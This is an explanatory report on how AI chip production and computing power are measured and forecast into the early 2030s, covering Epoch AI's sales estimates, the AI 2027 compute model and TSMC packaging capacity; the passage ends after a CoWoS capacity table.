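# Growth of AI chip production and computing power into the early 2030s

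## How AI computing power and its growth are measured

AI computing power, usually called compute, is the capacity of specialised processors to do the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers need it to train models and to run them for users (inference). Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google (with its TPUs), Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. These five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

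The world's supply of AI computing power has been doubling in less than a year, and forecasts of what AI will do in the 2030s depend on assumptions about how long that will last. These forecasts can appear to disagree more than they do because they measure growth in different units. Two analysts may both report the growth of "chip production" when one is counting silicon wafers and the other is counting arithmetic operations per second. Chips improve with each generation, so the count of operations will grow much faster than the count of wafers, even if the analysts agree about every factory.

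### How an accelerator is made

Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer then sends the layout to a manufacturer, nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC, and production has four steps.

A fab (a chip factory) starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves bare. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds dozens of processors, known as logic dies. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

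The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it in their own fabs. They stack memory dies and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS, the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a base layer that carries signals between them. A package that fails at this stage also wastes the logic and memory inside it.

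Finally, server makers mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks, and a data-centre operator supplies power and cooling. Chip counts tend to leave this step out, even though chips can't train AI models until they are installed and powered.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components converts chips into wafers with a short formula:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

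Suppose a wafer has room for 30 chips, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the packages survive. Each wafer then gives about 20 finished chips, and a million chips need 50,000 wafers. If the fab raises its die yield to 80%, chip output grows by 14%, to 1.14 million, with no increase in wafer output.

Timing also differs along the supply chain. Epoch AI assumes that logic wafers are finished about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and that memory goes into packaging about eight weeks before. Much of what Nvidia sells in the spring therefore uses wafers finished in the winter.

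### What each unit counts

Counting chips is the easiest way to measure AI computing power and probably the least informative, because chips differ so much in performance. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down model for China, has about 15% of the computing power of an H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022. The B300 of 2025 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so one B300 equals about 17 H20s. Counts also depend on what is considered a chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data converts the figure to 3 million chips.

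To add up chips of different speeds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

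Other forecasters use a slightly different measure. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, multiplies a chip's rate of operations by the number of bits in each, giving the H100 a score of about 15,800. The choice of measure makes little difference in most cases, because a chip usually works twice as fast with numbers half as long.

Either way, the comparison uses chips' specifications on paper, while real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports an index that includes both factors for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own). Capacity grew 4.6x in a year on that index, compared with 2.6x when measured in 8-bit operations alone. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how fast the hardware is improving for some of its most important work.

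Gigawatts measure electricity, and "a gigawatt of AI" can refer to the rated power of the chips, the capacity of the computing hardware or whole facility, or average consumption, which can easily differ by a factor of two. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million of them have a rated power of one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site needs roughly twice as much because servers, networking and cooling also draw power. Data on individual data centres often give IT power, which Epoch AI defines as the capacity needed for the computing hardware. According to Epoch AI, the facility total is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

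Spending is a poor measure of computing power because the amount per chip depends on which costs are included. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Nvidia sells it for roughly $33,000 to $42,000. In a complete server rack, the price per chip is $44,000 to $49,000, based on figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The building, power supply and cooling cost extra. Epoch AI has estimated Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

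Nvidia's sales show how far the units can diverge over the same months. The figures below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, counting two dies for each Blackwell chip and one for each older chip.

| Nvidia's AI chip sales, January to September | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.6 million | 3.3 million | 1.25x |
| Logic dies | 2.6 million | 5.3 million | 2.0x |
| Rated power of the chips | 1.6 GW | 3.3 GW | 2.0x |
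| Spending on the chips | $57 billion | $104 billion | 1.8x |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 2.1 million | 6.0 million | 2.9x |

All five rows describe the same shipments. The number of dies is a proxy for wafer use, since old and new dies are broadly similar in size. It suggests that Nvidia's wafer use about doubled while its chip count rose by only a quarter, so the chip count would miss most of the growth in physical production.

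The spending row covers what buyers paid for chips, which is far more than the chips cost to produce. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components estimates that all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2025 cost roughly $53 billion to produce, about half of what Nvidia's customers alone spent in nine months.

Sales also differ somewhat from production. Nvidia built some 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that US export rules then stopped it from selling, and it reportedly held around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI includes these unsold chips when it estimates production. Including them would raise the chip count in the 2025 column considerably, and the computing power by less.

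### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so 2.5x means growth of 150%. After *t* months, a quantity with growth factor *G* has multiplied by *G* to the power of *t*/12. Setting that equal to two and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

| Growth factor | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
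|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 7 months | 391 |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 98 |
| 2.25x | about 10 months | 58 |
| 1.65x | about 17 months | 12 |
| 1.25x | about 37 months | 3 |

These particular factors all come from published estimates. Epoch AI fitted 3.3x to sales of computing power since 2022, and Epoch AI later found about 2.5x a year since 2024. The remaining factors are forecasts by Dean: 2.25x for the world's stock of AI computing power through 2027, 1.65x for chip production over the same years, and 1.25x for chip production once wafers run short after 2027. The gap between 2.25x and 1.65x looks like a dispute between an optimist and a pessimist. In fact both numbers belong to one model, and one equation connects them:

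growth in computing power = growth in physical output × growth in computing power per unit of output

A hypothetical industry makes 1 million chips in one year, each equal to one H100. The next year it makes 1.5 million chips, each equal to 1.4 H100s. Physical output has grown 1.5x, while computing power has grown 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1x, from 1 million to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. At these rates, chip output doubles in about 20 months and computing power in about 11 months. If the factories then stop expanding but the designs keep improving at the same rate, yearly output of computing power still grows 1.4x. Dean's forecast combines growth rates in the same way, multiplying 1.65x for production by 1.35x for chip efficiency to get about 2.25x.

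The equation holds for any unit of output, as long as the efficiency term uses the same unit. In the Nvidia example, the number of chips grew 1.25x and computing power per chip grew 2.3x, which multiply to the 2.9x in the table. Measured in gigawatts, output grew 2.0x, but computing power per watt grew only 1.4x because Blackwell chips are bigger and draw more electricity. These multiply to 2.8x, which differs from the table's 2.9x only because of rounding. Multiplying growth in gigawatts (2.0x) by growth in computing power per chip (2.3x) would wrongly give 4.6x, because it counts the larger size of the new chips twice.

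Over longer periods, growth rates also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015, and performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years (1.3x a year). The same overview gives two rates for performance per watt, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. These do not quite match, because 40% a year would double efficiency in about two years, while a doubling in 2.7 years is closer to 30% a year.

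Recent records for the largest single data centre support the higher rate, about 1.4x a year in computing power per watt. Since mid-2024, the record has doubled every seven months in computing power, by Epoch AI's count, and every ten months in IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the annual growth in computing power by the annual growth in IT power gives this rate. A range of 1.3x to 1.4x seems fair, but over ten years the low end compounds to about 14x and the high end to about 29x.

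### Annual additions and installed stock

A growth rate for "AI compute" can describe either the computing power of the chips sold in a year (annual additions) or all the computing power in existence (the installed stock). Writers often mix up the two. For example, the headline of Epoch AI's chart describes growth in total available capacity, but the 3.3x figure beside it comes from a regression on the quantity sold each quarter.

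If annual additions of AI computing power grow by the same factor every year for long enough, the total stock grows by that factor too, so both measures give the same growth rate. At a steady 2.5x a year, 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and 84% is less than two years old.

The two diverge when growth changes. Suppose an industry has added 2, 4, 10, 24 and 60 units of computing power over five years, for a total stock of 100. Additions then stay at 60 a year.

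| Year | Additions | Stock, no retirement | Growth | Stock, chips retire after five years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 60 | 160 | 1.60x | 158 | 1.58x |
| 2 | 60 | 220 | 1.38x | 214 | 1.35x |
| 3 | 60 | 280 | 1.27x | 264 | 1.23x |
| 4 | 60 | 340 | 1.21x | 300 | 1.14x |
| 5 | 60 | 400 | 1.18x | 300 | 1.00x |

In the first year after the boom ends, the stock still grows by 60%. Someone watching only the stock could take years to notice that production had levelled off. If chips are never retired, the stock keeps growing, but at a rate that falls towards zero. If chips are retired, the stock reaches a ceiling equal to yearly additions times the life of a chip, which is 60 × 5 = 300 for a five-year life and 180 for a three-year life.

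Epoch AI estimates that AI chips probably last three to six years. In a March 2025 analysis, it found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, though such chips are still used for other work afterwards.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because they hardly matter while sales grow this fast. That is right for now, since at 2.5x annual growth, chips more than five years old make up about 1% of the total ever sold. At 1.25x, they would make up a third, so including retired chips would badly overstate the stock if growth slowed that much in the 2030s.

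The example holds additions of computing power constant, which is a harsher assumption than a halt in fab expansion. If fabs stopped expanding but chips still improved 1.4x a year, additions would keep growing 1.4x a year, and the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. Replacing five-year-old chips with new ones would then give an operator about five times the computing power from the same electricity.

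Chips are also sold some time before they are switched on. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. The gap widens as sales grow faster, because a larger share of the chips sold has not yet been installed.

### Why a fitted doubling time is not a law

Analysts estimate a doubling time by fitting a straight line to sales plotted on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's fit to data since 2022 has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x growth a year, or a doubling every six to eight months. The interval assumes that a single growth rate held for the whole period and covers only the uncertainty in that rate.

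With more data, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing power grew roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The estimate of 3.3x a year averages these two periods and describes neither very well. Over five years, 3.3x a year gives four times as much growth as 2.5x, though the two rates differ only in which quarters were included in the fit.

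Growth rates measured over shorter periods can also mislead. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the TPUs Google shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Four such quarters in a row would mean 16x growth in a year, which is unrealistic. Short periods can also understate growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts.

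Trend lines fitted to past growth also include gains from two sources that run out. The first is a rising share of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 66% of it by value in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. This increase let AI chips grow faster than the memory industry, but a share of 90% cannot rise that much again. The second source is the use of shorter numbers in AI arithmetic, which has gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Each halving roughly doubled a chip's speed, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

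## What chip sales records show for 2022 to 2026

Chip companies report their revenue every quarter but rarely disclose how many AI chips they have sold. For its sales database, Epoch AI estimates the number sold from revenue. The estimates of 3.3x growth a year since 2022 and 2.5x since 2024 both come from this database, so their reliability depends on how accurate this conversion is.

### From revenue to chips

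Epoch AI estimates the chip sales of Nvidia, the largest seller, from the company's reported revenue for data-centre computing hardware. This revenue was $11 billion in fiscal 2023, $39 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, based mostly on what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices. For example, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Nvidia sold roughly 0.65 to 0.85 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips that quarter.

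A simulation repeats the calculation with many combinations of prices and product shares, which gives a median and a 90% interval. Most of the intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median, according to Epoch AI.

Until recently, Google kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI cannot estimate their numbers from Google's sales revenue. It uses the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom made $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024, and its executives said that custom processors brought in roughly 65 to 70% of its AI revenue. Subtracting Meta's purchases leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI then estimates the price of each TPU model from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

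The evidence on Huawei is much weaker. Outside estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI chose 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the method. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Correcting both numbers would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the world total at the time. That's a close match for an estimate built from revenue and press reports of prices. The check isn't fully independent, though, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly when its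 Hopper count came out above Nvidia's, according to its *Changelog*.

The estimate for Amazon was much further off. Epoch AI had inferred from satellite images and company statements about two data-centre campuses that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate in March 2026. Trainium2 chips are fairly weak, so the error was less than 4% of the world's AI computing power. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had concluded that Google switched to newer TPU models sooner than previously assumed. It therefore raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only 5%.

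These errors affect growth rates less than totals. If Epoch AI's prices are always 20% too high, its chip counts are too low by the same proportion each year, so the growth rate is still correct. A mistake about when a new chip generation arrived distorts growth rates more, because it shifts computing power from one quarter to another.

### The surge of 2023 and the growth since

Epoch AI published the database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents for all chips sold since 2022, with a rated power of over 10 gigawatts. Sales from the last months of 2025 brought the total to about 20 million by the end of that year.

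The stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, while additions were 2.7x those of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock's faster growth is a sign that additions had been growing faster before, because growth in the stock slows later than growth in additions. The rates of 3.3x, 6x and 2.5x a year all describe additions.

The fastest growth came in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google together added about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the same quarter of 2023, nearly six times as many. Most of the increase came from Nvidia's H100, whose quarterly sales rose from about 32,000 to 422,000. The growth came from better hardware as well as a rush of demand, since each H100 did about three times as much arithmetic as the A100 it replaced.

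Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* separates this surge from later growth, which changed Epoch AI's headline figure from a doubling every seven months to one every nine. Little of that change reflects a slowdown in 2026. The same kind of fit to the January 2026 estimates, starting in early 2024 instead of 2022, already gives about 2.7x a year, or a doubling every eight months. The newer data account for only the remaining drop from 2.7x to 2.5x.

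Before the database existed, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. The 2.5x figure differs in coverage and measures additions rather than the stock, but it looks more like a return to the earlier pace than a slump.

It is harder to tell whether growth has slowed further since 2024, because new chip generations make sales uneven. When Blackwell arrived, the industry's quarterly additions doubled in six months, from 1.4 million H100-equivalents to 2.7 million in the first quarter of 2025. Over the next six months they grew only 1.4x, to 3.9 million. These rates equal growth of 4x a year in the first period and 2x a year in the second, although only the stage of the product cycle had changed.

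The wait for Rubin may explain the weaker recent quarters in the same way, since Nvidia had not booked any revenue from it by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. A fit that starts in 2024 also has only about ten quarters of data, too few to distinguish a lasting slowdown from a pause between products. Epoch AI is right to leave the question open. Rubin's first few quarters of sales should help to settle it, though analysts could overestimate growth if they treat the initial jump as a new trend.

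### More chips, better chips and more power

Nvidia's records go back furthest, so they best show where the growth came from. The table sums Epoch AI's estimates, as of January 2026, for the third quarter of each year.

| Nvidia's AI chip sales, July to September | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.22 million | 0.40 million | 1.07 million | 1.03 million |
| Logic dies | 0.22 million | 0.40 million | 1.07 million | 1.92 million |
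| Rated power of the chips | 0.09 GW | 0.25 GW | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 0.07 million | 0.34 million | 0.83 million | 2.37 million |

The total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold each year grew 4.6x between 2022 and 2023, because Nvidia sold 1.8x as many chips and the average chip became 2.6x as powerful. It grew 2.4x the next year, entirely because Nvidia sold more chips. The average chip became slightly less powerful that year because Nvidia had begun to sell the cut-down H20 to China. Between 2024 and 2025, total computing power grew 2.9x. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips, but Blackwell made the average chip almost three times as powerful.

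Nvidia's production still grew in 2025, with the number of dies up 1.8x. Rated power is perhaps the best single measure of physical output here, since it reflects both the number of chips and their size. It grew 2.8x, then 2.6x, then 1.9x in successive years. Growth in physical output therefore slowed, even though growth in computing power picked up again in the last year. These figures cover only one company and one quarter a year, so the direction is more reliable than the exact factors.

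The figures for all five designers that Epoch AI tracked at the time are similar. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips grew 1.2x, their rated power 2.0x and their computing power 2.9x. These totals still include the overcount of Amazon's chips. With Amazon's own figure, computing power would have grown about 2.8x and rated power about 1.9x. In either case, computing power per watt grew a little over 1.4x.

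If the computing power added each year grows 2.5x annually and efficiency keeps improving at about 1.4x a year, the total rated power of new chips must grow about 1.8x a year. This lower growth rate is the relevant one to compare with forecasts for wafers, packaging and power stations.

Capital spending provides a rough check on the sales figures. The largest cloud companies have increased theirs by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought each year grows about 2.2x (1.7 × 1.3). That is a little below the growth in sales, but capital spending also covers land, buildings and other equipment, so the two needn't match exactly.

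### Google's TPUs in 2026

Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The number of chips rose from roughly 480,000 to 800,000.

The average TPU shipped in the third quarter was equal to about 2.5 H100s. Google's TPUv7 is equal to only 2.3, so the shipments probably included some newer chips. This fits CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reported that Broadcom began production shipments of the next model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter.

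The jump looks less dramatic over a full year. Broadcom was already shipping 700,000 to 800,000 TPUs a quarter in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's January estimates. Most of them were the small TPUv6e, which has less computing power than an H100. Google then moved to the TPUv7, which is about 2.5x as powerful as the v6e and costs roughly $12,000, almost three times as much. Quarterly shipments fell during this change and had only just recovered by the third quarter of 2026. The computing power shipped that quarter was about 2.5 to 3 times that of a year earlier, close to the growth rate of the whole industry.

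Broadcom's accounts also suggest that the doubling was a one-off. The company's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in the following quarter, an increase of 30%. Four consecutive quarters of 30% growth would multiply revenue by about 2.9. The revenue includes networking equipment and chips for other customers, so it tracks TPU shipments only loosely.

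Still, an extra million H100-equivalents in one quarter can affect the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the TPU shipments helped sustain the 2.5x trend. Nvidia was between chip generations in mid-2026, so additions to computing power depended more than usual on Google. The older sales series covers only Nvidia and omits these shipments, which is a good reason to prefer the broader database.

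### Capacity for running agents

H100-equivalents compare chips only by how fast they do arithmetic. Epoch AI considers this most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference is often limited by how fast chips can read memory or exchange data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. An agent working on a long task builds up a very long record, so the chip can spend more time reading memory than calculating. Developers also spread large models over many chips, which have to exchange results at every step.

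Suppose a chip needs 1 millisecond of arithmetic and 4 milliseconds of memory reading for each step, and does both at the same time, so the step takes 4 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would double its H100-equivalents but leave the step at 4 milliseconds. Doubling its memory speed would cut the step to 2 milliseconds and double the chip's output, with no change in H100-equivalents.

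Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published on November 9, 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with the sales database to calculate the 4.6x growth in capacity for agentic inference. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x over the same year, so a given amount of arithmetic supported about 1.8x as much agent work as a year earlier.

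Some of this gain probably can't continue at the same rate. Nvidia has recently moved most of its customers from servers with eight chips to racks that link 72, a much bigger step than most product updates bring, and it has added a lot of memory to each chip. The index also covers only one year so far, and a different workload would give a different growth factor.

For training compute, the right figure is still the 2.5x or 2.6x annual growth in arithmetic. The number of AI agents the world's hardware could run should grow faster than that, but it would be reckless to extend the 4.6x annual rate to 2030. At that rate, capacity would grow about 450-fold in four years, compared with 46-fold at 2.6x.

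### Beyond the reach of sales data

Sales data count chips that buyers have paid for, which may be months before anyone uses them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. However, Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives them.

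A change in the delay between sale and operation would also change the growth rate of working capacity. If the typical delay had fallen from two quarters to one by the end of 2025, the operating stock would have been a third larger than with the longer delay, even with the same sales. Delays could also lengthen, for instance if chips arrive before a site has electricity. Sales would then continue to grow while the extra chips sat in storage. The records also don't show how heavily owners use their installed chips.

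Epoch AI's database leaves out smaller chip designers, which Epoch thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta, for example, has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 and seems to have fallen short. These omissions hardly affect the growth rate unless the missing companies grow much faster than the rest, but they could start to matter, since CRN reports that Broadcom has begun to ship OpenAI's first chip.

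A sales trend also can't show whether demand or supply limited sales. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. If buyers had lost interest, prices would have fallen as 2.5x more computing power reached the market. Limited production therefore probably held sales below what customers wanted, and weaker demand is unlikely to explain the slower growth in early 2026.

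Growth that depends on supply can continue only as long as every part of the supply chain keeps up. A shortage of packaging or memory may not appear in sales records until it has reduced shipments, and the 2.5x trend could appear intact until that quarter. Forecasts for 2028 or 2030 therefore need direct estimates of how much the factories can make.

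## Forecasts built from packaging, memory and wafer capacity

To forecast chip output directly, analysts estimate how much packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic-wafer capacity AI chips will get in a future year. They then work out how many chips each component could support. The scarcest one sets the output:

chips = the smallest value of (component capacity available to AI ÷ amount needed per chip)

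Multiplying this number by the computing power of each chip gives the computing power added.

If suppliers have enough packaging for 10 million chips, enough memory for 8 million and enough wafers for 20 million, the industry can make only 8 million chips. A new packaging plant would not raise output until memory makers expanded too. The amount of each input needed per chip also changes over time. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM and the older H200 carries 141 GB, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so the same supply of memory equips about half as many B300s as H200s.

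### The production model in *AI 2027*

Dean used this method in April 2025 to forecast output through 2027. The model measures chip production by total silicon area, in units of one H100 chip, so a bigger chip counts as more production rather than better technology.

The model bases its packaging forecast on TSMC's recent expansion. CoWoS capacity had grown about 2.5x in 2024, and TSMC had announced growth of 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expected the company to beat this plan and assumed 2x a year. Dean then divided by 1.2, which leaves about 1.65x a year, because newer packages are harder to make, which can lower yields and force changes to production lines.

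HBM makers had expanded 2.5x in 2024, and the largest, SK Hynix, expected demand to grow 1.6x a year. Dean again assumed 2x growth and divided it by 1.2, because manufacturers were moving from stacks of 8 memory dies to stacks of 12 and 16.

Logic wafers looked plentiful. By Dean's estimate, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 and 3 nanometre capacity in 2023, and some of those lines were reportedly running at 70% of capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the wafers by 2027. Packaging and memory therefore limited the growth of chip production to 1.65x.

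The efficiency term comes mainly from Nvidia's product plans. Dean expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times the performance per unit of area over three years, or about 1.35x a year. Combined with production growth of 1.65x a year, this gives the forecast's 2.25x annual growth in computing power.

In Dean's yearly figures, production rises 4.5x, from 5.5 million H100-sized chips in 2024 to 25 million in 2027. The computing power added each year rises 12x over the same period, from 5 million to 60 million H100-equivalents.

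The forecast has chip production growing more slowly after 2027, when Dean expected wafers to run short, but gives no derivation for the rate of 1.25x a year. It has TSMC's leading-edge capacity growing by about 15% a year, so AI chips' share of the wafers would have to rise by about 9% a year to make up the difference.

With chip production growing 1.25x a year and efficiency still improving 1.35x a year, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.7x. It would double every 16 months, while chip production would take 37 months to double. Over three years, chip production would roughly double and annual additions of computing power would grow almost fivefold.

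### How the model compares with later estimates

Dean forecast that the world stock would be 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That falls between Epoch AI's later estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million in operation, but some errors in the forecast cancelled out. The table compares the forecast with figures derived from Epoch AI's total and its growth rates for 2025 (3x for the stock and 2.7x for additions).

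| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 | about 5 |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |

Dean started with a larger stock and then forecast too little growth. The starting stocks probably differ because Epoch AI's data begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, while Dean counted any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, whenever it was made. The two also define H100-equivalents differently, but that matters little for most chips.

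Annual additions are a better test than the stock because they don't depend on old chips. Epoch AI's figure for additions in 2025 is about 20% above Dean's, and the gap may be widening. Dean forecasts that additions will grow to 25 million in 2026, while Epoch AI's trend of 2.5x a year would bring them to about 33 million.

The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. That seems fair, though the forecast was published in April 2025, so its predictions for the end of that year were only months ahead.

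Nvidia's sales suggest that the model's cut for manufacturing difficulty was too large. In the first nine months of 2025, the company sold twice as many logic dies as a year earlier, compared with Dean's factor of 1.65x. Computing power per die rose about 1.4x, close to Dean's efficiency estimate of 1.35x. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) also supports a smaller cut, reporting that TSMC's packaging yields had passed 98% by May 2026. But yield is only part of the difficulty, because a bigger package also takes up more of each packaging wafer.

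### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for a single training run

In 2024, Epoch AI used similar methods to estimate how large a training run the chip industry could support in 2030. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. A run using the median number of chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁹ operations, about 45,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training.

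The calculation assumed that production of AI dies would grow 30 to 100% a year, in line with packaging and memory, and that AI chips would take around 20% of the leading-edge wafers made through 2030. It also assumed that one developer would hold 10 to 40% of the world's chips and have about 80% of its share free for training. If a developer held a quarter of the chips, a training run on 100 million chips would imply a world stock of about 500 million. The stock would have to grow 1.9x a year to reach that level by the end of 2030, from 20 million at the end of 2025, so the median is still plausible.

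Epoch AI's predictions about the obstacles have proved less accurate. It expected power to limit training first and chip manufacturing second, and thought wafers were unlikely to be the main limit on chip production. The H100s projected for 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the 5 nanometre node. It did consider that Nvidia might outbid phone makers for wafers, as Apple had once taken around 90% of TSMC's 3 nanometre output, but left this out of its main projection. By early 2026, Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer, and wafers had become one of the tightest constraints on AI chip production.

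### Packaging capacity through 2028

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so figures come from market researchers and equipment suppliers. Epoch AI compiled the year-end estimates for 2023 to 2025. The estimates for 2026 and 2027 come from equipment makers quoted by Taiwan's DigiTimes, whose article is reproduced in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Growth |
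|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 (expected) | over 130,000 | 1.9x |
| 2027 (target) | about 200,000 | 1.5x |
| 2027 (market hopes) | 240,000–260,000 | 1.8x–2.0x |

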